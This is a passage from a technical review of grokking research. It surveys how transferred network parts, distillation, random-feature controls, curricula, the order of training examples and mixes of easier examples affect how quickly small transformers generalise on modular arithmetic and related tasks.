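The method's design may make copying too early more harmful, because a poor donor may leave the recipient with an embedding that is narrow as well as uninformative. The donor's matrix has only four columns, so however training changes the recipient's embedding, it never holds more than four independent values per number, compared with 128 for a recipient trained from scratch. Four values are enough for the sine and cosine of two frequencies.

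### Frozen parts on a different operation

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested whether learned parts carry over between operations. They trained one-layer transformers on one operation modulo 97 until the models generalised, then placed either the embedding or the inner layers (everything between the embedding and the output layer) in new networks learning another operation. They froze the transferred parts so that training could not change them.

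Embeddings trained on addition made subtraction faster to learn, and vice versa. Frozen embeddings hindered learning when transferred between multiplication and either of these operations, in some cases even with 90% of the table as training data.

A frozen embedding from addition may not suit multiplication because the two operations need the numbers in different orders around the circle. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and the powers run 1, 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on. Multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition when the numbers are placed on the circle in this order. An addition embedding has them in the ordinary order, and the recipient network cannot rearrange them while the embedding is frozen. The inner layers could work the same way for both operations, because they add angles whatever the order of the numbers. Furuta and colleagues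 found that frozen inner layers from addition sped up multiplication, and vice versa, though they do not derive an exact algorithm for multiplication.

For harder operations, the table gives the smallest train fraction at which the network generalised within 300,000 steps. The lowest fraction in the table is 30%, and "none" means the network did not generalise at any fraction up to 90%.

| Operation to learn | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition inner layers | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication inner layers |
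|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* | 50% | 30% | 30% | none | 30% |
| *ab* + *b* | 50% | none | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (*a* + *b*)³ | 30% | 30% | none | none | none |
| *a*² − *b*² | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| *a*² + *ab* + *b*² | 80% | 90% | none | 70% | none |
| *a*³ + *ab* | 90% | none | none | none | none |

The addition embedding clearly helped with 2*a* + *b*. Networks trained from scratch reached a held-out accuracy of 3% with 30% of the table and 9% with 40%, whereas a network with the frozen embedding generalised with 30% of the table. The two tasks are close, since the new network has to double one angle before adding, and it can calculate the sine and cosine of the doubled angle from those already in the embedding.

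Such successes were rare for polynomials with squares or cubes. Furuta and colleagues tried ten of these with each of six frozen parts, namely the embedding and the inner layers from networks trained on addition, multiplication and subtraction. Of the 60 combinations, 38 raised the fraction needed or prevented generalisation, 18 made no difference and four lowered it. The addition embedding was the least harmful, lowering the fraction for one polynomial, raising it or preventing generalisation for three, and making no difference for six.

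Freezing makes this a severe test. Frozen inner layers from a subtraction network failed even when reused for subtraction, so a failure between two different operations does not prove that they have nothing in common. The inner layers may depend on the exact embedding they were trained with. However, the donor and recipient shared a random seed, so their parts were more likely to fit together than they would be in ordinary use.

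### Transferring parts that keep training

In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) kept training the transferred parts. The donor was a one-layer transformer that had learned *a* + *b* modulo 113, and the recipients learned 2*a* + *b* from 20% of the pairs. Jia transferred the embedding, the inner layers and the output layer in every combination, with 12 random seeds for each. Before training the recipients, Jia rescaled each transferred matrix to the norm it would have had at random initialisation, so the recipient received the relative values of the donor's weights but not their overall size.

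| Parts from the donor | Successful runs | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Inner layers | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output layer | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and output layer | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and inner layers | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Inner layers and output layer | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

Unsuccessful runs count as 30,000 steps, the limit, so the true mean for training from scratch is higher than 27,950. The two from-scratch runs that succeeded took about 17,700 steps on average.

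A run succeeded if it held 90% held-out accuracy over 21 checks, 50 steps apart. The step counts appear to include this 1,000-step window, which would mean that recipients with all three parts were at 90% after about 60 steps. In a separate set of ten runs, Jia's full-transfer recipients reached 90% by step 50, or about ten passes through the training set, which leaves almost no time for a memorisation phase.

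The inner layers were useless on their own but valuable when transferred with either of the other parts. In a one-layer network, leaving out the donor's embedding added only about 100 steps, so a new embedding could evidently adapt to the trained inner and output layers. With two layers, only two of 12 runs without the donor's embedding reached 95% accuracy within 10,000 steps, while all 12 runs with the full transfer did, after 158 steps on average. Which parts need to be transferred therefore depends on the recipient's depth.

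The size of the transferred weights mattered a great deal. When Jia transferred the embedding alone without rescaling it, the mean rose from 4,221 steps to 18,033. Truong and colleagues saw a much smaller change, about 15%, when they rescaled a network's weights after memorisation. One possible reason is that a donor's unscaled embedding is out of proportion to the untrained layers around it.

The speed-up does not come from weight size alone. In another of Jia's experiments, the donor had learned to add two handwritten digits, *y*₁ and *y*₂, modulo 10, and the recipients had to compute 2*y*₁ + *y*₂ modulo 10 from images of the digits. Recipients that started from ordinary random weights took 575 steps, those with random weights that matched the donor's norms took 475, and those with the donor's own weights, rescaled as before, took 158.

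Some of the gain on 2*a* + *b* comes from the order of the tasks. The donor learned addition from 20% of the pairs in 5,738 steps, while most networks failed to learn 2*a* + *b* from the same share in 30,000 steps. Addition is the easier task, so training on it first resembles a curriculum. The procedure also uses 2,554 solved additions that the from-scratch network never receives. The ratio between 1,058 and 27,950 steps is so large partly because 20% of the pairs is barely enough data to learn 2*a* + *b* from scratch.

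Full transfer can also lower accuracy, even when every part keeps training. Jia had donors learn to compose two permutations of five objects, *a* and *b*, and recipients learn *aba*⁻¹, the same composition followed by the inverse of *a*. The recipients were two-layer transformers, whose attention heads combine information from different input positions. With four heads of 32 dimensions, the network reached 43% held-out accuracy from scratch and 80% with all parts transferred. With two heads of 64 dimensions and the same number of parameters, it reached 99% from scratch but only 66% with full transfer.

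### Relapses after generalisation

Many of Jia's recipients later lost accuracy. Once a recipient had reached 95% accuracy, Jia continued training for 1,500 steps at the same learning rate. Held-out accuracy fell by as much as 22 percentage points on average in one-layer networks, 81 points in two-layer networks and 76 in three-layer ones. It then mostly recovered, to averages of 99.8%, 90% and 95%.

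Jia tested which layers caused the drop by taking two-layer networks at their lowest point, when average accuracy was 19%, and restoring one set of layers to its state before the drop. Restoring the inner layers brought accuracy back to 66%. Restoring the embedding and output layer left it at 12%, so most of the damage came from changes in the inner layers. Once the network had generalised, freezing everything except the last inner layer limited the drop to about one percentage point. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth worked almost as well.

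Networks trained from scratch also relapse, so transfer is not the sole cause. In a preliminary set of four from-scratch runs, three generalised, and all three then lost between 14 and 30 points before recovering. Relapses make the speed-up depend on how the experimenter defines success. The two-layer recipients with full transfer first reached 95% after an average of 158 steps, but they took an average of 7,896 steps to hold 90% over 21 consecutive checks, with unfinished runs counted at the limit of 10,000.

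### Learning from another network's outputs

A trained network can also pass on what it has learned through its outputs. In knowledge distillation, a student network trains to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to every possible answer, and usually trains on the correct labels too. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used teachers that had learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 to train students on the same operation modulo 107.

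The teacher's answers are often wrong for the student. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113 but 23 modulo 107. The networks read two numbers, the operator and the modulus in that order, and answer at the modulus. Because the answers differ, Singh and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at the operator, before the modulus appears, rather than its final answers. They aimed to pass on general features of the operation that do not depend on 113.

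A student trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 107 without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With a teacher, it generalised quickly on both operations even without weight decay, although weight decay improved the result.

Singh and colleagues describe this as grokking below the critical data size, which they put at about 25% of the pairs. But Jia's donors learned addition modulo 113 from 20%, and in experiments by Varma and colleagues the critical size for that task was below about 12%. It is therefore more accurate to say that the teacher lowered the data needed with one set-up and one training budget. The student also benefited indirectly from the teacher's training data, which was 35% of the table modulo 113.

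The same paper includes a simpler form of pre-training, in which a network that had learned one modulus continued training on the other. It generalised to the new modulus quickly and without the usual delay, but its accuracy on the old one collapsed, which suggests that it overwrote its old features instead of adding new ones. When Singh and colleagues added distillation to the second stage, accuracy on the old modulus stayed nearly perfect. Some delay remained when data was scarce. In those runs, accuracy on the new modulus rose to about 92% and then jumped to 100% only near step 28,000.

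A larger network trained on both moduli at once with ordinary labels failed when either modulus had too little data. When it was trained only on the outputs of two teachers, one for each modulus, it learned both, although with 25% of the pairs for the new modulus it fell short of perfect accuracy because the teacher for that modulus was also imperfect.

### Random features and plentiful data

A frozen part from a donor network might help because of what the donor learned, or merely because freezing leaves fewer trainable weights to memorise with. Frozen random features provide a control because they contain nothing learned.

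When Furuta and colleagues froze random embeddings, their networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each of the 97 numbers gets its own random list of 128 values, and these lists are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can construct any embedding it needs from them. Frozen embeddings learned on multiplication hindered addition, so features learned for the wrong task can be worse than random ones.

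Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, ran this control on a task where trained features did help. The network reads the digits of a whole number *n* and writes the digits of *n*/2 if *n* is even or 3*n* + 1 if it is odd, which is one step of the Collatz sequence. A six-layer encoder reads the input and a six-layer decoder writes the answer. The donor network had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 numbers written in base 8. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze its encoder, attached a new decoder, and compared the resulting network with one that had a frozen random encoder and one trained entirely from scratch.

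| Starting point | 1,000 training numbers: held-out accuracy at step 18,000 | 50,000 training numbers: steps to 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder, frozen | 96% | 5,000 and 6,000 |
| Random encoder, frozen | 27% | 2,750 in both runs |
| Whole network from scratch | 37% | 1,500 in both runs |

With 1,000 numbers, the trained encoder helped greatly, and the new decoder reached 95% by step 2,000. Freezing the encoder does not explain this, because the frozen random encoder did worse than training the whole network.

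To test what the encoder contributed, Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted linear classifiers to the internal values of the trained and random encoders. The last digit of the input was equally easy to read from both. The first digit of the answer depends on several input digits, because carries pass between them. A classifier could read it from the trained encoder after a few hundred labelled examples, but was less accurate on the random encoder with every number of examples tried. The donor had learned combinations of digits that a new decoder could not learn from 1,000 numbers.

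With 50,000 numbers the order reversed. Training from scratch was fastest and the trained encoder was slowest. The trained encoder may have been slow partly because the donor was trained only on numbers up to 10,000, while the new task went up to 200,000 and so included inputs one digit longer. The comparison also used only two seeds and one learning rate. Even so, the random encoder led to the same final accuracy as the trained one, so with this much data the decoder did not need the donor's features.

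In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments, as in those of Power and colleagues, the delay before generalisation disappeared with enough data, leaving no memorisation phase for a donor network to shorten. Transfer on modular arithmetic also helped most clearly when the training set was small, between 20% and 30% of the table. In these experiments, transferred features mostly make up for missing examples.

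Where more examples are available, adding them can take less computation than pre-training. With numbers up to 10,000 in base 8, a network trained from scratch on 5,000 of them reached 90% accuracy at step 4,000, while a comparable network trained on 1,000 had not reached 90% after 58,000 steps.

### When a donor pays for itself

If training the donor costs *D*, training one recipient costs *R* and training the same network from scratch costs *S*, then using the donor for *n* recipients saves compute when

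*n* × (*S* − *R*) > *D*

For the experiments that report all three costs, this gives the number of recipients needed.

| Experiment | Donor | Recipient | From scratch | Recipients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, addition, eight-layer transformer | 2.8 s | 71.1 s | 392.7 s | 1 |
| Jia, 2*a* + *b* | 5,738 steps | 1,058 steps | at least 27,950 steps | 1 |
| Jia, digit images, *y*₁ − *y*₂ | 4,933 steps | 158 steps | 1,421 steps | 4 |
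| Jia, digit images, 2*y*₁ + *y*₂ | 4,933 steps | 158 steps | 575 steps | 12 |
| Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 50,000 numbers | 500,000 steps | 5,000 to 6,000 steps | 1,500 steps | never |

Training a donor for a single recipient saves compute overall when the donor is much smaller than the recipient, or when the recipient's task is very slow to learn from scratch. Neither condition holds for the digit images. Transfer made the recipient learn three to nine times faster, but training a donor and using it once took several times more compute than training the recipient from scratch. Those donors trained until their accuracy peaked. A shorter run might have been enough, which would reduce the number of recipients needed before the donor saves compute overall.

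How long a donor has to train varies between tasks. A donor at 30% accuracy was good enough for Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez saved a donor's encoder at several points in its training and trained a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. The donor generalised near step 44,000. The decoder reached 33% accuracy with the encoder from step 10,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. In this experiment, which used a single seed, the features kept becoming more useful long after the donor had generalised.

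The saving in data is also limited to labelled examples of the new task. With a frozen addition embedding, Furuta and colleagues' network learned 2*a* + *b* from 30% of the table, about 2,800 pairs, where a network trained from scratch needed 50%, or about 4,700. If the donor also trained on 30% of its table, as was usual in their experiments, the two tasks together used about 5,600 pairs. Singh and colleagues' student generalised from about 2,300 pairs modulo 107, compared with roughly 3,400 without a teacher, but the teacher had used about 4,500 of its own. Starting from a trained network is therefore worthwhile when examples of the new task are scarce and examples of the old one are easy to obtain, or when a trained donor already exists for another reason.

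## Experiments that change the order or difficulty of training examples

A curriculum needs no donor network, so any saving must come from the choice and order of a single network's training examples. The idea predates deep learning. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when the training text included complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple ones and gradually added complex ones.

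Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named curriculum learning in 2009. DadOps' *Curriculum Learning from Scratch* explains that they required the training examples to become more varied over time, and each stage to add examples without removing any. In one of their experiments, a network learned to recognise shapes better when it trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then on less regular shapes.

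Wu and colleagues (2021) later ran thousands of experiments on the order of examples. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports that they found only marginal benefits when the labels were clean and training ran to convergence, and that they attributed most of the benefit to the changing size of the training set. Curricula might therefore have little to offer grokking experiments, which also use clean labels and long training. They still need to be tested on grokking, though, because a curriculum could shorten the delay before generalisation without changing the final accuracy.

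### A division table that grows

Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2026), in *Predator-Prey Model*, tested curricula on division modulo 97. They took their schedules from *Guiding Grokking* (2025), in which Chen and Wang had applied curricula to modular arithmetic. In one schedule, the modulus stayed at 97, but the network at first saw only pairs of numbers below 5. The limit then rose to 25, 49, 73 and 97, with 800 epochs at each stage. This schedule roughly halved the wall-clock time to generalisation. Other schedules from Chen and Wang gave no detectable speed-up, and neither did changing the modulus or enlarging the vocabulary during training.

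The early epochs were much shorter than the later ones, which affects how to interpret this result. The table shows the approximate length of an epoch at each stage, assuming that half of the available pairs are used for training in batches of 512.

| Numbers below | 5 | 25 | 49 | 73 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available pairs | 16 | 576 | 2,304 | 5,184 | 9,216 |
| Steps per epoch | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

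The untreated network needed about 4,000 epochs, or 36,000 steps. The five stages of the curriculum also last 4,000 epochs but take only about 16,000 steps, so the total time would be expected to halve even if the number of epochs hardly changed. The saving is still real, because the network trains on the full table for only about 1,000 epochs, a quarter of what the untreated network needed.

The first stage has about eight training pairs, too few for any network to learn division from, so the network can only have memorised them. This evidently did no lasting harm. But Lopatin and colleagues do not say how many runs they compared, and they note that the time to generalisation varies strongly between runs. The gain is also modest compared with the gains from other changes they tried. Replacing the standard optimiser, AdamW, with a related one called NAdam cut the number of epochs to about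 2,000. Their own optimiser, which makes one copy of the network's weights follow another through regions where the training error is nearly flat, cut it about a hundredfold.

### Adding rules one at a time

A curriculum can also add tasks instead of numbers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number depends on the previous two:

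*q*ₜ = *a*₁*q*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*q*ₜ₋₂ (mod 127)

The pair (*a*₁, *a*₂) is the rule. Starting from 1 and 2, the rule (1, 1) gives 3, 5, 8, while the rule (2, 3) gives 7, 20, 61. The network sees only the sequence, so it has to infer the rule before applying it. Modular addition is the special case with the rule (1, 1) and a single prediction.

When Chen and colleagues trained on all the rules together, a two-layer network learned two rules. Larger networks learned three or four (the paper gives both figures), and using six layers or four times the width did not raise this further. Their curriculum started with two rules and added another whenever held-out accuracy reached 95%, keeping the earlier rules in the training data. With this curriculum, two-layer networks learned five rules and four-layer networks learned ten.

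They also tried hiding 10% of the numbers in sequences from two rules. A four-layer network trained on everything at once did not generalise to both rules within 1,200 epochs. It passed 98% accuracy with either of two curricula, one that added the second rule later and one that began hiding numbers only after the network had learned both rules. Accuracy on the first rule fell temporarily when the second was added. Accuracy also dropped when the hiding began, but returned to 98% within 40 epochs.

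This curriculum works much like the transfer experiments. At each stage, the network starts on a new rule after generalising on others. All the rules add multiples of two numbers, so features learned for one should work for the others. Jia's recipients benefited in the same way when they moved from *a* + *b* to 2*a* + *b*.

The experiments show only whether a network generalises within a training budget, so they don't measure how long the delay lasts. The test with hidden numbers allowed 1,200 epochs, whereas Chen and colleagues normally allowed 6,000, so joint training might have succeeded later. The curriculum also used held-out accuracy to decide when to move on. This doesn't give the network any answers, but it is information that joint training doesn't use.

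### The same examples in four orders

In these curricula, the network sees different examples at different stages. LeDoux kept the examples the same and changed only their sequence. The task was addition modulo 9973, with 300,000 training pairs, about 0.3% of the table. Every network saw each pair once per epoch and started from the same weights. LeDoux compared four orders:

- In the stride order, LeDoux sorted the pairs by the remainder of *a* after division by 99, and then by *a* itself. The first number therefore runs 0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199. This order was the same in every epoch.
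- The fixed random order came from a single shuffle and was also the same in every epoch.
- The reshuffled order changed at random every epoch, as in normal training.
- The answer order sorted the pairs by their correct answer.

| Order | Main run, held-out accuracy | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 99.5% by epoch 487 | 5 of 6 generalised within 700 epochs |
| Fixed random | 99.5% by epoch 659 | 6 of 6 generalised within 700 epochs |
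| Reshuffled | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | 1 run |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | 1 run |

The reshuffled network memorised all its training pairs, but the network trained on pairs sorted by answer did not learn even those. With sorted pairs, each batch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch contained different ones. A network can reduce its error on such batches by favouring the current batch's answers regardless of the input, which may be why the network trained on them learned so little about the inputs.

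LeDoux's explanation for the success of fixed orders starts from the fact that each training step moves the weights, so the next batch acts on a slightly different network. If batch A comes before batch B and the learning rate is η, the gradient for B is approximately

∇*L*_B(*w*) − η*H*_B(*w*)∇*L*_A(*w*)

where *L*_A and *L*_B are the errors on the two batches and *H*_B describes how the gradient for B changes as the weights *w* move. The first term does not depend on what came before B, but the second does. Reshuffling gives B a different predecessor every epoch, so the second terms point in varying directions and mostly cancel. Their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A fixed order repeats the same sequence, so the terms can add up in proportion to the number of steps.

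The embeddings support the claim that order affects what a network learns. With the stride order, the strongest frequency was 101 on all six seeds, even though each seed used a different sample of pairs. Successive values of *a* in this order differ by 99, and at frequency 101 a step of 99 rotates the angle by 99 × 101 / 9973 = 1.003 turns. Neighbouring examples therefore have almost the same angle at this frequency, and the angle drifts slowly over the epoch. The network with the fixed random order learned other frequencies, of which 2205 was the strongest at first.

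The fixed orders greatly shortened the time to generalisation, but it is less clear whether they removed the memorisation phase. Held-out accuracy still lagged behind training accuracy by the usual measures. With the stride order, training accuracy reached 90% near epoch 140, while held-out accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux argues that a fixed order does remove the phase, because the Fourier features start to form within a few epochs. However, Nanda and colleagues also found Fourier features developing throughout the flat stretch of an ordinary grokking run, so their early presence does not distinguish fixed-order runs from ordinary ones.

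The mechanism is also only partly tested. At various points in training, LeDoux compared the gradient over a real epoch with the average over three reshuffled epochs from the same weights. The part that differed made up 83 to 89% of the gradient's size in all four orders, including the two that failed, so the explanation for which orders work must depend on its direction rather than its size. LeDoux acknowledges that the theory did not predict a fixed random order doing about as well as the stride, and suggests that any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some periodic pattern that a network can use for modular addition. Other tasks may not have such a pattern.

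The missing seeds matter less for the main comparison than they might, because 11 of the 12 runs with fixed orders generalised within 700 epochs, while the reshuffled run had not generalised after 5,000. But there was only one reshuffled run, with one weight decay and learning rate, so it cannot show how ordinary training would do with better settings.

With more data, the advantage nearly disappears. LeDoux trained one-layer networks on 2,500 pairs modulo 97, or 26.5% of the table, and a first comparison on one seed gave fixed orders an advantage of about 20%. Averages over five seeds depended on weight decay:

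| Epochs to generalise, modulus 97 | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 230 | 390 | 1,375 |
| Fixed random | 230 | 381 | 1,206 |
| Reshuffled | 253 | 437 | 1,776 |

A fixed random order reduced the number of epochs by 9% under the strongest weight decay and by 32% under the weakest. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made the network trained on reshuffled examples seven times faster, a far larger effect than any change of order.

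Grokking can happen without reshuffling. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so there was no order to vary, and their network still took thousands of epochs to generalise. LeDoux accepts this and claims only that varying the order contributes much of the delay when networks train on small batches. On the same grounds, LeDoux could reply to Wu and colleagues that their curricula reshuffled the examples within each stage and so would have lost any benefit of a fixed order.

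### Easier examples in a fixed mix

Easy examples can also help without a schedule if they are in the training data throughout. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025, updated from a 2024 paper) used this approach to train transformers to add as many as 128 numbers, whereas earlier work had managed at most six.

Their easy examples contain many zeros. To make an example with *N* positions, they first choose how many to fill, with the probability of filling *n* proportional to 1/√(*N* − *n* + 1). They then put random numbers in those positions and zeros in the rest. With 16 positions, about 15% of examples have every position filled and about 4% have only one. The test examples have random numbers in every position.

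With this mix, a network adding 16 numbers modulo 257 gave an answer at most 1 away from the correct one in 99.8% of cases. When the training data matched the test data, the figure was 1.2%, the same as guessing. In a run with 64 numbers, the network became accurate first on examples with few filled positions and later on fuller ones, which is the order a curriculum would impose. Mixing in shorter inputs also made parity learnable at lengths where training on full-length inputs alone gave 50% accuracy.

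Saxena and colleagues saw no grokking in these runs. Their ten million training examples are a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the networks learned gradually without overfitting. The experiment shows that easy examples can make a task learnable, but it cannot test whether they shorten the memorisation phase, because there was none.

They suggest that zeros help because the sum then passes the modulus fewer times. But the network learned just as well when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number, such as 3,176 for the modulus 3,329. Sums containing many copies of 3,176 pass the modulus many times, so these examples may instead be easy because few positions vary.

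*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) changes the answers instead of the inputs. For a random 10% to 40% of the training examples, the network has to give the sum modulo *Kq* instead of modulo *q*, where *K* is a whole number from 4 to 9. For example, if *q* = 113 and *K* = 4, the sum 60 + 70 + 100 = 230 passes 113 twice, leaving 4, but it does not reach 4 × 113 = 452, so the easier answer is 230. The inputs come from the same distribution in training and testing.

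They compared this with Saxena and colleagues' mix by the share of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Training examples | Auxiliary modulus | Mix with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 numbers, modulo 257 | 100,000 | 93.0% | 11.8% |
| 16 numbers, modulo 257 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| 64 numbers, modulo 97 | 100,000 | 83.2% | 0.9% |
| 64 numbers, modulo 97 | 1,000,000 | 97.4% | 58.7% |

Kikuchi and colleagues say their method needs a tenth of the data, but they also went through each training set only ten times, whereas Saxena and colleagues went through 100,000 distinct examples 1,000 times. Saxena and colleagues' network then added 16 numbers modulo 257 to within 1 of the correct answer in 99.3% of cases, so a network trained on the mix with zeros can learn this task from 100,000 examples if training continues for long enough. The auxiliary modulus seems to greatly reduce the amount of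 training needed, but it is less clear how much it reduces the number of distinct examples needed.

Their explanation for the advantage is that zeros make the training inputs unlike the test inputs. They prove that if the average loss on inputs without zeros is at least ε and the training loss is at most δ, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at least

ε(1 − 1/*q*)^*N* − δ

For 32 numbers modulo 113, the factor that multiplies ε is 0.75. But the mix fills all 32 positions in about 10% of its examples, so a network with a low loss across the whole mix must do reasonably well on inputs without zeros, unless it has memorised its training examples. The bound therefore matters most when data is scarce, which is also when the mix with zeros did worst. The mix was also much more sensitive to the network's design than the auxiliary modulus was. On a smaller task, removing the bias terms from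 a network trained on the mix cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%.

### Several operations at once

Mixing different operations has less predictable effects than mixing easy and hard versions of the same operation. Furuta and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97 together. It learned all three, but it needed more than the 30% of each table that was enough to learn each operation alone. Multiplication was the slowest to generalise. This fits their transfer results, because here a single embedding has to serve both addition and multiplication.

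Some polynomials did benefit. On its own, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² had needed 80% of the table, but it generalised from 30% when the network also learned *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)². The three are closely related:

*a*² + *ab* + *b*² = ½[(*a*² + *b*²) + (*a* + *b*)²]

Every number has a half modulo 97 (half of 1 is 49, for example), so a network that can compute the two easier expressions has nearly everything it needs to compute the harder one. The mixture reduced the number of examples needed for the hard operation but not the total, since 30% of three tables is about 8,500 examples and 80% of one is about 7,500. Mixtures with cubic polynomials raised accuracy without reaching perfect generalisation. All these results come from three seeds.

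Chen and colleagues found that adding data from another task can help or harm generalisation, depending on the amount. They trained networks on two recurrence rules and varied the share of examples from each. Networks generalised on the second rule when trained on 30% of its examples, but failed when 5% of the first rule's examples were added. They failed on the first rule when trained on 30% of its examples, but generalised when 50% of the second rule's were added. One possible reason is that a network given very few examples of a rule can only memorise them, which interferes with learning the other rule. With enough examples of both, the network may be able to use the same features for each.

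### Shortcuts and gaps in what the network learns

The choice of training examples can affect which solution a network finds as well as when it finds it. Villani, Daniels and colleagues studied this in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, using language models learning Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects. For example, if a player can take one to three objects from a pile, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. Leaving an even number is a cruder version that works some of the time, and a model's performance can stall at a shortcut like this. The researchers found that a curriculum could either teach the model such shortcuts or help it avoid them.

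Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in longer recurrences. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals 2*q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄, which uses only two earlier numbers. Their network learned this shortcut readily but did poorly on the first prediction in each sequence, where *q*ₜ₋₄ does not yet exist. When they gave that first prediction 40 times its normal weight in the loss, the network learned the original rule. Accuracy on later predictions then took longer to rise, because the shortcut was easier to learn for those. Removing a shortcut can thus delay generalisation on some measures while producing a more complete solution.

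A network may also generalise to new pairs of numbers and still fail when the format changes slightly. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) wrote addition modulo 97 as text and trained a network on half of the pairs. The network was right 99% of the time when the sum came at the start of the text, but only 0.7% of the time when eight characters of filler came first. Yudin then trained networks with a curriculum that began with sums starting 10 to 30 characters into the text and widened the range to 70. Accuracy was at least 97% at every tested position from 16 to 64, but only about 6% at position 0 and 8% at position 8, which the curriculum left out. The curriculum may not account for all of the improvement, because the training also used four versions of each example and penalised inconsistent answers. Yudin measured robustness and not the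 timing of generalisation, so the curriculum's effect on the delay is unknown.

### Harm from starting with part of the data

The main objection to training on part of the data first is that it may permanently reduce the network's accuracy on new data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the full training set as well as networks trained on everything from the start, but did worse on new images. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies all the weights by a factor below one and adds a little random noise before training on the full dataset. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept much of the speed gained from the earlier training.

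Saxena and colleagues ran the closest test on modular arithmetic. They compared their fixed mix with a curriculum that used only the easier examples first and then the whole mix. They tried several ways of ranking difficulty and changing stages, and reported the best. The figures are averages over eight runs for modulus 257, with answers counted as correct if they were within 1 of the true answer.

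| Numbers to add | Fixed mix | Easier examples first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 95.8% | 85.1% |

The curriculum also gave less consistent results on the harder tasks, though it was still far better than training without extra easy examples, where the network performed no better than chance. The harm comes from separating the easy examples from the rest, and it grows with task difficulty. These networks did not overfit, so the experiment cannot show whether memorising a small first batch causes similar harm.

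"Shrink and perturb" may help a network replace features it learned from the partial data, because shrinking the weights makes each update larger in proportion. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) examines the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the weights. In a one-block transformer learning addition modulo 117, raising this rate again could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that did so also made the features change faster. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the experiment changed the learning rate rather than the sequence of examples.

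A curriculum also needs to preserve what was useful in the earlier stage. *When Does Curriculum Learning Help?* (Arora, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which a curriculum provably improves generalisation if training penalises the distance from an earlier solution. This penalty helps if the first stage produced features that suit the full task. If that stage mostly produced memorised answers, it helps to move the network away from its earlier weights, as "shrink and perturb" does.

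Chen and colleagues reduced the second risk by adding each new rule only after the network had reached 95% held-out accuracy on the existing rules. Lopatin and colleagues changed stages after a set number of epochs, whether or not the network had generalised. Only one of the schedules they tried gave a speed-up.

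## Experiments with pre-training on language and formal data

Most pre-trained networks have learned from text rather than arithmetic tables, and their developers have already paid for that training. If it also shortened the memorisation phase on a new task, the saving would cost almost nothing extra. The argument that it should do so runs as follows:

1. Pre-training leaves structure in a network that other tasks can use. To predict the next word, for example, a network has to keep track of nested phrases and of which numbers tend to appear together.
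2. The new task needs some of that structure.
3. Fine-tuning can reach it. In other words, gradient descent uses the inherited structure instead of memorising the new examples or building new features.
4. The network therefore finds the rule sooner than one that starts from random weights.

Even if every step is right, the argument supports only a shorter time to generalisation. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising might not shrink, because the same structure may also speed up fitting.

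### Learning zero from text without arithmetic

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language helps a network learn the number zero. The idea comes from developmental psychology. Children can recite number words before they know what the words mean, and according to one theory, the words serve as placeholders until children attach concepts to them. Similarly, a network trained on text containing "nothing" and "none" might attach the symbol 0 to something it already represents.

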